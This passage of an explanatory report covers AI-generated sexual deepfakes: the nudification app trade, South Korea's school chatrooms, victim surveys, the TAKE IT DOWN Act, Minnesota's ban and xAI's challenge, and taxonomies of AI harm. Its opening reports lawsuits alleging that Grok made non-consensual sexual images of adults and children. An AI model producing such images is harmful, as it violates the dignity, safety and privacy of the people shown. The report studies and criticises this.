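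AsiaOne notes that both complaints draw heavily on news investigations. The complaints add no independent evidence where they repeat those findings, but the states may obtain internal records as the cases proceed.

New Mexico sued on 1 December and named Musk personally. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) quotes the state's complaint, which alleges that Grok made "dozens" of sexual images of adults and children in the state without their consent. That is far fewer than 3 million, but the state says it can connect these images to real people who did not agree to them, which none of the large counts attempted. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued. According to Harrison Dupré, their case involves pictures made from school yearbook and homecoming photographs.

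The defendants have not yet had to answer most of these allegations in court. Clubic reports that SpaceX, in the documents for its stock market listing, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. SpaceX gave the figure to warn investors what the cases might cost, without conceding that it did anything unlawful.

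## Nudification apps and the people they are used against

Businesses were selling nudification services well before X gave Grok its editing feature, and they continued after X restricted it. Most work like any other online shop, with free samples, subscriptions and referral commissions. Outsiders can inspect these shops and estimate their traffic fairly easily, but the people in the photographs are much harder to study, and many of them never learn that an image exists.

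### What the sites sell

For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues went through 20 nudification sites in July 2024 as a customer would and recorded each site's content, claims and prices. They uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to these businesses, so the study covers what the sites advertised but not how well the products worked.

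Nineteen of the 20 apps specialised in images of women. Most showed pictures of undressed women on the first page, and a few referred to the person in the photograph as "your girl" or "your girlfriend". Nine offered to put her into a sexual scene as well as undress her. Only ten mentioned that the user needed her consent, three of them only in the terms of service, and none of the 20 tried to check for it. Seven required her to be an adult, but stated this only in the terms of service.

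People could use a nudification app on their own pictures, or on a partner's with permission. Gibson and colleagues point out that parts of the sex industry already verify the age and consent of performers, so a site that wanted to allow only consensual use could adopt similar checks.

The average price was $0.31 an image at each site's cheapest paid level. One site where a person did the work charged $20. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, the same team compares an average of $0.64 on the nudification sites with the $87.50 that people on the MrDeepFakes forum charged for a commissioned video. That comparison exaggerates the fall in price because a video takes more work than a picture, but the $20 site suggests that prices did fall.

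### How many people visit

The largest recent count is *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harms. It found 181 sites that could make sexualised images from an uploaded photograph, with an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Of the 163 sites accessible from Britain, two verified that visitors were adults.

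Probably far fewer than 40 million people a month were using these tools to make fake nude images of someone. ISD also counted face-swapping and general editing tools that lacked safeguards, and many of their visitors may have had innocent purposes. The ten busiest sites in ISD's count received about 54 million visits a month. Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates digital deception, counted just over 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten leading sites that it classed as nudifiers.

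The choice of sites also makes growth hard to measure. An earlier ISD count found almost 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The later count, less than a year afterwards, was about twice as high, but it covered nearly six times as many sites. Indicator's total for its ten leading sites rose by only 4% in six months, although visits to one of them more than doubled. Customers seem to move between sites often, so rapid growth at one site is weak evidence that overall use is growing rapidly.

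### Customers, payments and suppliers

Just over half the visits to the ten busiest sites ISD examined were direct, meaning that people typed the address or used a bookmark. Another quarter came from search engines and 16% from links on other websites. Social media accounted for 3.6% and display advertising for 2.7%. YouTube and X were the largest social media sources. Indicator likewise reports that the most popular services rely more on adult websites, content creators and repeat customers than on social media advertising.

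Indicator nevertheless found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms in 2025. Advertising may matter more to new services, which have no repeat customers yet. Even for the ten busiest sites, 2.7% of visits amounted to 4.4 million in three months.

Many sites also pay commission to people who bring in customers. Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied had affiliate programmes, and the six that disclosed a rate offered 25% to 50% of the revenue from new customers. ISD describes a service that claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million at rates of up to 40%, which would imply at least $6.5 million in sales through affiliates alone. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* reports a payout claim of the same size that its investigators could not verify. Services recruiting promoters have a reason to exaggerate what those promoters earn.

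Estimates of the trade's total income are rough because the operators publish no accounts. Lakatos, an investigative researcher writing for Indicator, examined 85 sites and estimated their turnover at more than $36 million, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Indicator believes this is the first such estimate.

Cryptocurrency was the most common way to pay in 2024. Seventeen of the 20 sites accepted it and five accepted nothing else. ISD looked closely at 28 sites in 2026 and found that some card payments passed through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which makes it harder for card companies to see what the customer is buying. Some services also took Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. ISD found the names of PayPal, Stripe and Square on dozens of sites, which can reassure customers, but did not confirm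 that the sites could take payments through them.

The sites depend on a few large technology companies. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites that Lakatos examined, and users could sign in to 53 of them with a Google account. ISD found that 104 of the 181 sites it examined used Cloudflare. ISD does not suggest that the companies know what these sites do, although Lakatos had already published similar findings about some of the companies.

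These suppliers can seriously disrupt the trade by withdrawing. MrDeepFakes, which had more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off and it lost data. ISD found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. Operators prepare for such losses, however. ISD identified at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator, so an operator can lose one site and keep selling through another.

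Suppliers have much less influence over people who make the images on their own computers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counts almost 35,000 downloadable models built to reproduce particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads. Its researchers analysed more than 2,000 of them in detail and found that 96% targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers.

### South Korea's school and university chatrooms

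In August 2024 a South Korean broadcaster exposed a Telegram chatroom in which university students shared deepfake pornography of female classmates, DW reported. Journalists and police soon found similar chatrooms. Members supplied pictures of people they knew, so the photographs were easy to get and other members could often recognise the victim. Fortune (2024) reported that one room had 1,200 members, who also shared addresses and student IDs. A web page listing affected schools and universities received 3 million views within days, which reflects public alarm more than the number of victims.

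OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) reports that South Korean police received 297 reports of sexual deepfakes in the first seven months of 2024, up from 180 in all of 2023, and that 74% of the 178 suspects were aged 10 to 19. Michigan Public reported that minors appeared in more than half of the deepfakes that a government-run victim support centre had traced and deleted that year.

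Police began a crackdown on 28 August. Reports rose from 1.85 a day to 12.66 a day over the next four weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. The publicity probably led people to search for images of themselves and report what they found, which is a more likely explanation than a sevenfold increase in offending. By 14 October police had 921 reports and 474 suspects, The Phnom Penh Post reported. Of the suspects, 381 were teenagers, including 71 who were too young to be criminally liable.

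Police recorded 1,553 deepfake cases in a longer crackdown from November 2024 to October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). That is about 4.3 a day, a third of the rate in the first weeks after the scandal but more than double the rate before it. Financial News counts 1,827 cases because it includes child abuse material made with deepfakes. According to The Korea Herald, the 3,557 suspects mentioned in news reports are for all cybersex crime, and police took 221 of them into custody.

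Teenagers' share of deepfake suspects in South Korea fell from 80% in October 2024 to nearly 62% a year later, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes in South Korea* (2025). But police accused 556 teenagers in the first eight months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025). The number of adult suspects must therefore have grown faster, either because more adults were making the images or because police had become better at catching them.

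At a forum in Seoul in August 2026, police team leader Cho Seung-no said that many young suspects had treated the images as entertainment to share with friends and did not realise they were committing a serious offence. Police had sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign platforms and received answers to about 58%. Overseas sites rarely comply with the Korean regulator's removal requests. The regulator can have Korean internet providers block the page, but the image stays online elsewhere. Telegram, however, deleted material and apologised during the 2024 scandal, according to OECD's *South Korea Investigates Telegram Over Deepfake Sexual Crimes* (2024).

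### What surveys measure

Police figures leave out people who never report, so researchers also use surveys. The usual baseline is the ten-country survey by Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), which Bengio and colleagues cite. Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, published two newer surveys, *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) and *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports results from 11 countries.

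| Survey | Who answered | Question | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | More than 16,000 people in ten countries | Has someone generated non-consensual intimate images of you? | 2.2% |
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 | As far as you know, has anyone ever made deepfake nudes of you? | 6% |
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | The same people | Do you personally know someone who was a target while under 18? | 13% |
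| Thorn, autumn 2024 | The same people | Have you ever made deepfake nudes of someone else? | 2% |
| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 | As far as you know, has anyone ever made deepfake nudes of you? | 4% |
| Thorn, late 2025 | The same people | Have you ever made deepfake nudes of someone else? | 2% |
| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries | Has anyone turned images of you into sexual deepfakes in the past year? | Up to 4%, depending on the country |

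The share of people who know a target (13%) can exceed the share who say they are one (6%) because many people can know the same victim. Suppose a school of 1,000 pupils has ten victims, each known as a victim to a different group of 50 pupils. Half the school could truthfully say they know a victim, although only 1% are victims. The share who admit to making an image tends to be lower still, because one person can make images of a whole class and some makers will lie about it. In Thorn's first survey, that share was 2%, or only 24 people.

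Surveys miss victims who never learn that an image of them exists, and *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) gives this as one reason its own rates may be too low. The undercount could be large. If two-thirds of victims never learned of the image, a survey that recorded 4% would be missing another 8%. Careless answers can also inflate the rate, which matters when the true rate is small. If one respondent in a hundred carelessly ticked "yes", those answers would account for a quarter of a 4% result.

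The fall from 6% to 4% among American teenagers is weak evidence of a decline, because the margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 percentage points with samples of this size. Thorn also recruited from volunteer panels, which adds uncertainty that the margin doesn't include. The second survey ended on 1 December 2025, just before the surge of images on X.

Boys were at least as likely as girls to call themselves victims in both surveys, which is surprising because nearly all the sites specialise in women. In the first survey, 10% of boys aged 13 and 14 said they were victims, but that is only about 15 boys. Girls may be less likely to find out about images of themselves, or boys may be counting pictures that friends made as a joke. Thorn says the result for younger boys needs further investigation.

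UNICEF's headline figure of at least 1.2 million children who "disclosed" such images also needs care, because only about 11,000 children took part in the survey. Researchers estimated the total by applying the national rates to each country's population of young internet users. The household samples are a strength, since they covered at least 91% of each country and did not rely on volunteers from online panels. Lakatos mentions a much higher rate from Spain, where one in five young people told Save the Children that they had been targeted as minors. Differences in the sample and the wording probably explain much of that gap.

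### What is known about the effects

There is less evidence about how the images affect victims than about the trade in them. Gibson and colleagues write that victims suffer serious mental health effects, but the study they cite for this is one they also describe as research on non-synthetic images. Its participants experienced the abuse "in and through their bodies" and felt that it had altered their sense of bodily integrity. It is reasonable to expect similar effects from realistic fakes, but a study of real photographs can't show whether the effects of fakes are as severe or last as long. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called for more extensive research over a longer period.

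In a Thorn survey, 82 young people knew that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Of these, 34% told a parent or another trusted relative and 21% reported the person responsible to the police. Among respondents who had not been victims, 62% expected to tell a relative and 53% expected to go to the police. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few victims. Some of the real cases may have been milder than those the other respondents imagined, but fear of blame or disbelief also keeps victims quiet, and some go without help.

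In the same survey, 84% of respondents thought that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. When Thorn asked them why, 31% mentioned emotional or psychological effects, 30% damage to reputation and 25% that people believe the images are real. Most of these respondents were not victims, so their answers reflect young people's opinions rather than victims' experiences. Among the 9% who saw no harm, the most common reason was that the image is fake. One 16-year-old girl wrote that the panic is gone "as soon as everyone knows it's a deep fake".

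### Why a known fake still harms

Some of the harm comes from deception. If an employer finds a fake sexual video of an applicant and believes it is real, the applicant may not be hired, and proof that the video is fake could undo some of the damage. Gibson and colleagues cite the law professor Danielle Citron on employers who turn women away because searches for their names bring up such videos.

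The altered pictures Grok made on X harmed women's dignity by showing them as sexual objects to strangers and to people who knew them. This harm didn't depend on deception, because readers could usually see the request to Grok directly above the picture. Citron argues that sexual deepfakes "hijack people's sexual and intimate identities" even though the bodies in them belong to someone else.

Some of the people who request the images say they want to humiliate someone. ISD examined posts from more than 30 platforms and found a user on 4chan, an anonymous forum, who wanted to "leak" a fake nude into a woman's group chat while she was at her most unstable. Another asked for pictures of a teacher to threaten her job. The disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, herself a target, has written that the images are meant to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women", as Indicator reports. But ISD could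 study only public posts. Customers who never show the images to anyone may have other motives, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

A known fake can also put someone in danger. Addresses and student IDs shared in the Korean chatroom showed 1,200 people where to find the women and girls in its pictures, and a stalker could use that information even if he knew the nudes were fake. Blackmail can also work with a known fake, because a victim may pay or comply to stop her family from seeing it. Bengio and colleagues report that people also use sexual deepfakes to abuse their partners.

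People who have not been targeted also fear these images. In a nationally representative survey of 1,403 British adults, cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming targets of deepfake pornography. UNICEF found that up to two-thirds of children in some countries worried about fake sexual images of themselves. Worry is a lesser harm than being targeted, but it could lead people to take down their photographs or avoid public life.

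The hardest case is an image that its maker keeps private and its subject never discovers. It doesn't deceive or frighten anyone, so any harm has to come from using her body and likeness without her consent. Surveys of victims can't settle whether that alone counts as harm, and the image may not stay private.

Labels and detection tools can reduce deception but do little to protect the dignity or safety of the people shown. Seven of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied put watermarks on their pictures and charged customers to remove them. A customer who didn't pay got a picture with a visible sign that it was artificial, but it still showed a real woman naked without her consent.

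## What the law treats as the offence in sexual deepfakes

Laws against sexual deepfakes differ mainly in the act they forbid. The main American law punishes people who publish an image, England and Wales also punish people who make one, and Minnesota has tried to penalise the companies that supply the tools. A law against publishing can't help a victim until somebody posts the image, whereas a ban on tools can help much earlier but is more likely to block harmless pictures.

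### Publishing an image

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with technology, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not tell from an authentic one.

If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors also have to prove that she did not consent to publication, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. Consent to the making of an image does not count as consent to its publication. Prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and psychological, financial and reputational harm all count. Someone who posts a fake as a joke can therefore be guilty if it distresses the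 woman in it. The maximum sentence is two years.

The definition depends on how realistic the image is, not on whether anyone believed it. Writing "this is AI" under a convincing fake would probably not protect the person who posted it, though a large watermark across the picture might. Crude fakes fall outside the definition even if they humiliate the person shown.

Many of the pictures that Grok made on X also fall outside the Act. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law, which broadly requires uncovered genitals or female nipples, or sexual activity. A picture that puts a stranger in a bikini therefore usually isn't a digital forgery under the Act.

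Making an image and keeping it is not an offence under the Act, but threatening to publish it can be. Someone who threatens to post a fake of an adult in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or distress can go to prison for up to 18 months. The offence covers blackmail even when both sides know the image is fake.

### Removal within 48 hours

The U.S. Congress gave platforms a year to set up a way for people to request removal, and the requirement has applied since 19 May 2026. It covers services that mainly host material from their users and sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The person shown, or someone they authorise, sends a signed request that identifies the image, states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies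 it knows about. The Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer protection regulator, enforces the requirement.

A platform has to act only when it receives a request, so the duty doesn't help a woman who doesn't know the image exists. It also may not cover cropped or altered copies, so a woman who reports the original might have to report those separately.

Critics worry more that platforms will remove lawful images. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, agrees that NCII is a serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's text partly supports this concern. The criminal offence excludes matters of public concern, but the removal duty does not. The Act sets no specific penalty for a false report and gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. It also protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, while one that leaves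 an unlawful image up risks a federal penalty. Platforms have two days to decide, so they will often find it safer to delete.

The Act is also hard to apply to private messaging. It excludes email but does not expressly exclude messaging services, and a company can't search its users' messages for an image if encryption prevents it from reading them.

Supporters can reply that the duty covers only intimate images. A moderator can usually tell at a glance that a critical article or an ordinary photograph of a politician doesn't qualify. The platform can check the signature and contact details, and it breaks the law only if it fails to "reasonably comply". Delay also harms victims, because other people can copy an image while a platform investigates.

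These are good answers to the fear that politicians will use the law to silence critics, but they are weaker when the disputed image does show nudity. For example, someone could impersonate an adult performer and report pictures that she published herself, and a moderator could not spot the fraud from the pictures. The number of requests that platforms receive and reject would help show how common such abuse is, but the Act doesn't require platforms to publish it.

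### A conviction and two seized websites

Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law, creating national framework* reports that the first conviction under the Act came in April 2026. In June the Justice Department seized the web addresses CFake.com and SOCFake.com, in what prosecutors called the first such seizure under the Act. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the sites let users browse by tags such as "rape" and "degradation". French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, and the sites had about 200,000 user accounts.

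The Act requires courts to confiscate property used in the crime when they sentence someone, and procedures taken from drug law let a judge authorise seizure earlier. American investigators had interviewed one of the women shown, who said the images were forged and non-consensual and had caused her psychological harm. Her account covers several points prosecutors would have to prove at trial.

Seizing a web address doesn't delete the files behind it, so an operator can publish them again at another address. The arrest of an alleged administrator in Nice may therefore matter more than the seizure. That arrest depended on Italian police, who found the site and passed their evidence to France.

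### The stalled right to sue

The Take It Down Act does not expressly let victims sue. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) notes that a 2022 law lets people sue over real intimate images, but that it is unsettled whether the law also applies to fakes. The DEFIANCE Act would settle that question. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026.

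Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) summarises a bill that would let a victim sue anyone who knowingly made a sexually explicit deepfake of her, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that she did not consent or have recklessly ignored the possibility, and labelling the image as fake would be no defence. The victim could claim either her actual losses or damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the case involved sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She would have ten years to sue from the time she discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later.

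The House of Representatives has not voted on the bill. On 17 November, Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, asked members to pass it, and CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described it as stalled. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends.

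Even if the bill passes, a victim will need to know whom to sue, and according to testimony to Minnesota's legislature, more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. A teenager who altered a classmate's photograph is also unlikely to be able to pay $150,000 in damages.

### Making an image

England and Wales made the creation of a sexual deepfake a crime on 6 February 2026, when an offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. The offence covers anyone who intentionally creates a realistic intimate image of another adult without their consent and without reasonably believing they consent. Asking someone else to create one is also an offence. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anybody shared the image or meant to cause distress, but a defendant can argue that they had a reasonable excuse.

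Parliament treated the use of a person's likeness in a sexual image without their consent as a wrong in itself, so the offence covers an image that its maker keeps private and its subject never discovers. It limited the offence to images that look like photographs or film, so a pencil drawing of a naked colleague is not covered, even if it shows much the same thing.

Private images leak, and once one is online it may be impossible to remove every copy. That risk is one reply to the objection that the state has little reason to punish a private act that its subject never learns about. A creation offence lets the police act when they find the image on somebody's phone, even if he hasn't posted it. But they will seldom find one, so the law's practical effect may depend more on whether it deters people than on how many it convicts.

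### Supplying the tool

Minnesota's law targets companies because one tool can serve thousands of users. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify an image or nudifying one for them. It also bans advertising such services. It exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill, which presumably protects ordinary photo-editing software.

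Each unlawful access, download or use can cost the company up to $500,000. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. The law took effect on 1 August 2026. Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at nudification operators, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, but Minnesota was the first state to ban the technology outright.

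Three women targeted by the same man testified for the bill. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes Jessica Guistolise, who learned that a close friend had made pornographic images and videos of her from a family photograph on her private Facebook account. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. Guistolise was afraid to leave the house for weeks and still doesn't know where the images are. A law against publishing such images would help her only if she could show that someone had posted them.

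### xAI's challenge to the ban

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In a filing that Masnick and Moody, in *Nudification stories*, quote, the company lists what the law leaves out. It does not require that the person shown objected, that the company knew what it was doing or that anyone published the image. It has no exemption for art, medicine or political parody, and no protection for companies that try to prevent misuse.

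The definition of an intimate part is also broad and includes the groin, the buttocks and the inner thigh. The legal commentator Kathryn Tewson points out that Grok would break the law by changing her sundress into a bikini in a photo, even at her own request.

Masnick, in *Nudify stories*, compares the ban with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. The court relied on that law's requirements that the sharing be intentional and without consent, and on its exemptions for journalism, medicine and research. The new law has none of these limits. xAI also objects to the penalties. According to TechSpot, xAI calculates that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion, which assumes a court would impose the maximum every time.

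Minnesota replies that xAI is challenging the whole law before the state has enforced it, so xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its constitutional ones. The state also argues that any free speech right at stake belongs to Grok's users, and that xAI can simply adjust its tool.

There is also a practical argument for leaving consent out. A company can't easily tell whether the person in a photograph agreed, and having the user tick a box wouldn't prove it. But that doesn't explain why the law has no exemption for medical images, or why it covers inner thighs. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil-liberties group, nevertheless supports the bill (*HF 1606*, 2026), while *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department has sided with xAI.

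Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. The second ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. Masnick considers that an ordinary amount of time to prepare a constitutional case. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes Frank's finding that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State".

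A federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was a single sentence without reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026), so it reveals little about how the court will rule. The pause may also protect only xAI, because the company originally asked for enforcement to be stopped against itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's July *Order* (2026). The attorney general is the only defendant, so victims might still be able to bring their own lawsuits.

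In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) thinks the appeal may settle what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable. Minnesota's law requires neither knowledge nor intent. If the court requires knowledge, a state could probably still pursue an app that advertises undressing women, but would have a harder case against a general image generator whose safeguards had failed.

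### Bans in Europe

The European Union uses both criminal law and product rules to address sexual deepfakes. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making a sexual deepfake and then publishing it without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to comply and may pass stricter laws.

In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add nudification to the practices that the AI Act prohibits. The agreed ban covers AI systems sold for making sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images. Companies were to comply by 2 December 2026. The ban takes account of consent and safeguards, which xAI says Minnesota ignored. Because it applies to the AI system itself, it could reach Grok's own website and app, which the Digital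 Services Act did not cover.

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools, and in January 2026 it said the Crime and Policing Bill would make supplying them a crime. It described the targets as tools designed to make intimate images without consent. That description fits most specialised apps, but the maker of a general image generator could argue that it designed its product for another purpose.

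### One image under all these laws

Suppose Adam uses an app to make a realistic nude image of Beth, an adult colleague, and keeps it on his phone. Months later, his friend Carl copies it without asking him and posts it on a social network. Beth did not consent to the image being made, copied or posted.

| Who | Take It Down Act | Law in England and Wales | Minnesota's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, who made the image | No offence | Guilty of creating it | Does not apply |
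| Carl, who posted it | Guilty if he meant to harm Beth or did harm her | Guilty of sharing it | Does not apply |
| The app's owner | No offence, because it published nothing | Liable only under a law against supplying such tools | Up to $500,000, and Beth can sue; the law is on hold during xAI's appeal |
| The social network | Must remove the image within 48 hours of Beth's request | Has duties under the Online Safety Act | Does not apply unless it offers the tool |

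If Adam had sent the image to Carl, he would also have committed the English sharing offence, which covers sending an image to one person. The American law does not define "publish", so it is less clear whether a private message counts. Carl might also argue that he thought the picture was real and so did not knowingly publish a forgery. The DEFIANCE Act would let Beth sue Adam for making the image as well as Carl for posting it.

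The EU's directive fits this case badly because its clause on deepfakes describes one person who both makes an image and publishes it. Adam only made this image, and Carl only published it. The directive's separate clause on sharing intimate images might cover Carl, and national laws can go further than the directive.

### Images of children

If Beth were 15, Adam could be guilty in both countries without showing the image to anyone. Under American law, a picture altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct is child pornography, and possessing it is a crime. The Take It Down Act excludes such images from its own offences, so prosecutors use the older laws, which carry much longer sentences. The Act's offence for minors covers other intimate fakes, such as some simple nudes. For these, prosecutors do not have to prove a lack of consent, but they must prove that the publisher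 meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is three years.

Minnesota's attorney general defends the nudification ban partly as a measure against child sexual abuse material. Masnick objects that such material was already illegal and that the ban is not limited to images of minors. Both points are correct, but the older laws mainly target people who make, share or keep the images, while the ban also makes the company that supplies the tool liable.

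The law in England and Wales has long treated a realistic fake image of a child much like a photograph. Making an indecent one carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one is a separate crime. These laws also apply to young offenders, so a 15-year-old who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph can commit a far more serious crime than an adult who does the same with a photograph of an adult colleague.

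## How the main taxonomies group these harms

Taxonomies of AI harm classify different things depending on their purpose. Some sort risks, meaning things that could go wrong, while others sort the tactics people use or the injuries victims suffer. Criminal law instead divides sexual deepfakes by what each person did with the image, because courts have to decide who is guilty. Taxonomies also differ in scope. ATT&CK covers only attackers' techniques and the Breakout Scale only the spread of influence operations, but broader schemes have to cover disinformation, cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes.

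Four of these schemes are recent enough to cover image generators. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks that earlier frameworks describe. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorts tactics found in press reports. Bengio and colleagues group emerging risks for an audience of policymakers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) lists the risks of generative AI for organisations that build or use it.

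| Scheme | Disinformation | Cyberattacks | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation |
| Marchal and colleagues | Several tactics, including falsification and sockpuppeting | No tactic of their own | Non-consensual intimate imagery |
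| Bengio and colleagues | Influence and manipulation | Cyberattacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| NIST | Information integrity | Information security | Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content |

### Mutually exclusive and exhaustive categories

Categories are mutually exclusive if nothing fits into two of them, and exhaustive if everything fits into at least one. Months of birth are both, because everyone was born in exactly one month. Library shelves for novels, French books and books over 300 pages would be neither, because *Les Misérables* would belong on all three and a short English biography would belong on none.

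Overlaps and gaps between categories matter most when people count incidents. If an incident fits more than one category, somebody has to choose where it goes, and that choice changes the totals. A harm that the categories leave out looks rare.

Taxonomies of AI harm usually divide harms by several principles at once, so one harm can fit more than one category. NIST acknowledges that it labelled each risk by its "outcome, object, or source". For example, information security is something to protect, while obscene content is something a model produces. An email that impersonates a bank to steal a password fits two of NIST's categories, since NIST mentions phishing under information security and fraudulent impersonation under information integrity.

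Overlap between categories is harmless when a company uses a taxonomy as a checklist, since considering phishing twice wastes only a few minutes, but it causes problems when someone uses the checklist to produce statistics.

### From 21 risks to more than 1,700

*Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), an early taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, groups 21 risks into six areas. It separates false information that a model gives its users from malicious uses, such as disinformation campaigns, fraud and code for cyberattacks. It covers systems that produce text, so it does not list sexual images of real people among the risks.

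By 2024 there were dozens of frameworks for classifying AI risks, and they used words like "privacy" inconsistently. Slattery and colleagues set out to combine them into a common frame of reference. They searched academic databases, asked each framework's authors to suggest others, and followed citations in both directions. They copied each risk into a database with a quotation and a page number. Then they sorted the risks using the existing classification that fitted best, changing its categories whenever a risk didn't fit.

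Version 4 of the MIT AI Risk Repository, the current edition, came out in December 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first edition had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. Version 4 has more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks.

Some of the collection's 1,700 entries overlap. When it covered 65 frameworks and 1,612 risks, about 33 of the frameworks discussed the subcategory that includes disinformation. That subcategory held 6% of the entries, or roughly 97, and many of them probably describe the same danger in different words.

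### Who caused it, on purpose or not, and when

Slattery and colleagues gave the repository two schemes because some frameworks describe causes and others describe hazards, and they found that the two kinds of category did not match. Their causal scheme classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment, when people start using the system.

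Each question also allows the answer "other", so every risk gets exactly one answer to each question. The "other" category is large, with 31% of the risks for intent, 25% for timing and 20% for cause. The team coded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation, so these figures partly reflect how vaguely the sources describe risks.

The causal scheme normally classifies disinformation, cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes the same way, as human-caused, intentional and occurring after deployment. It can therefore separate them from a chatbot's mistakes but not from each other. The scheme also becomes harder to apply as AI agents do more of the work. If a person picks the victim and an agent decides how to break in, "human" and "AI" are both reasonable labels for the cause.

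### Why sexual images are filed with scams

The domain scheme has seven domains and 24 subdomains. All three harms belong mainly to the malicious actors domain, which has two very broad subdomains. The disinformation subdomain also covers surveillance and censorship, and the cyberattack subdomain also covers chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons.

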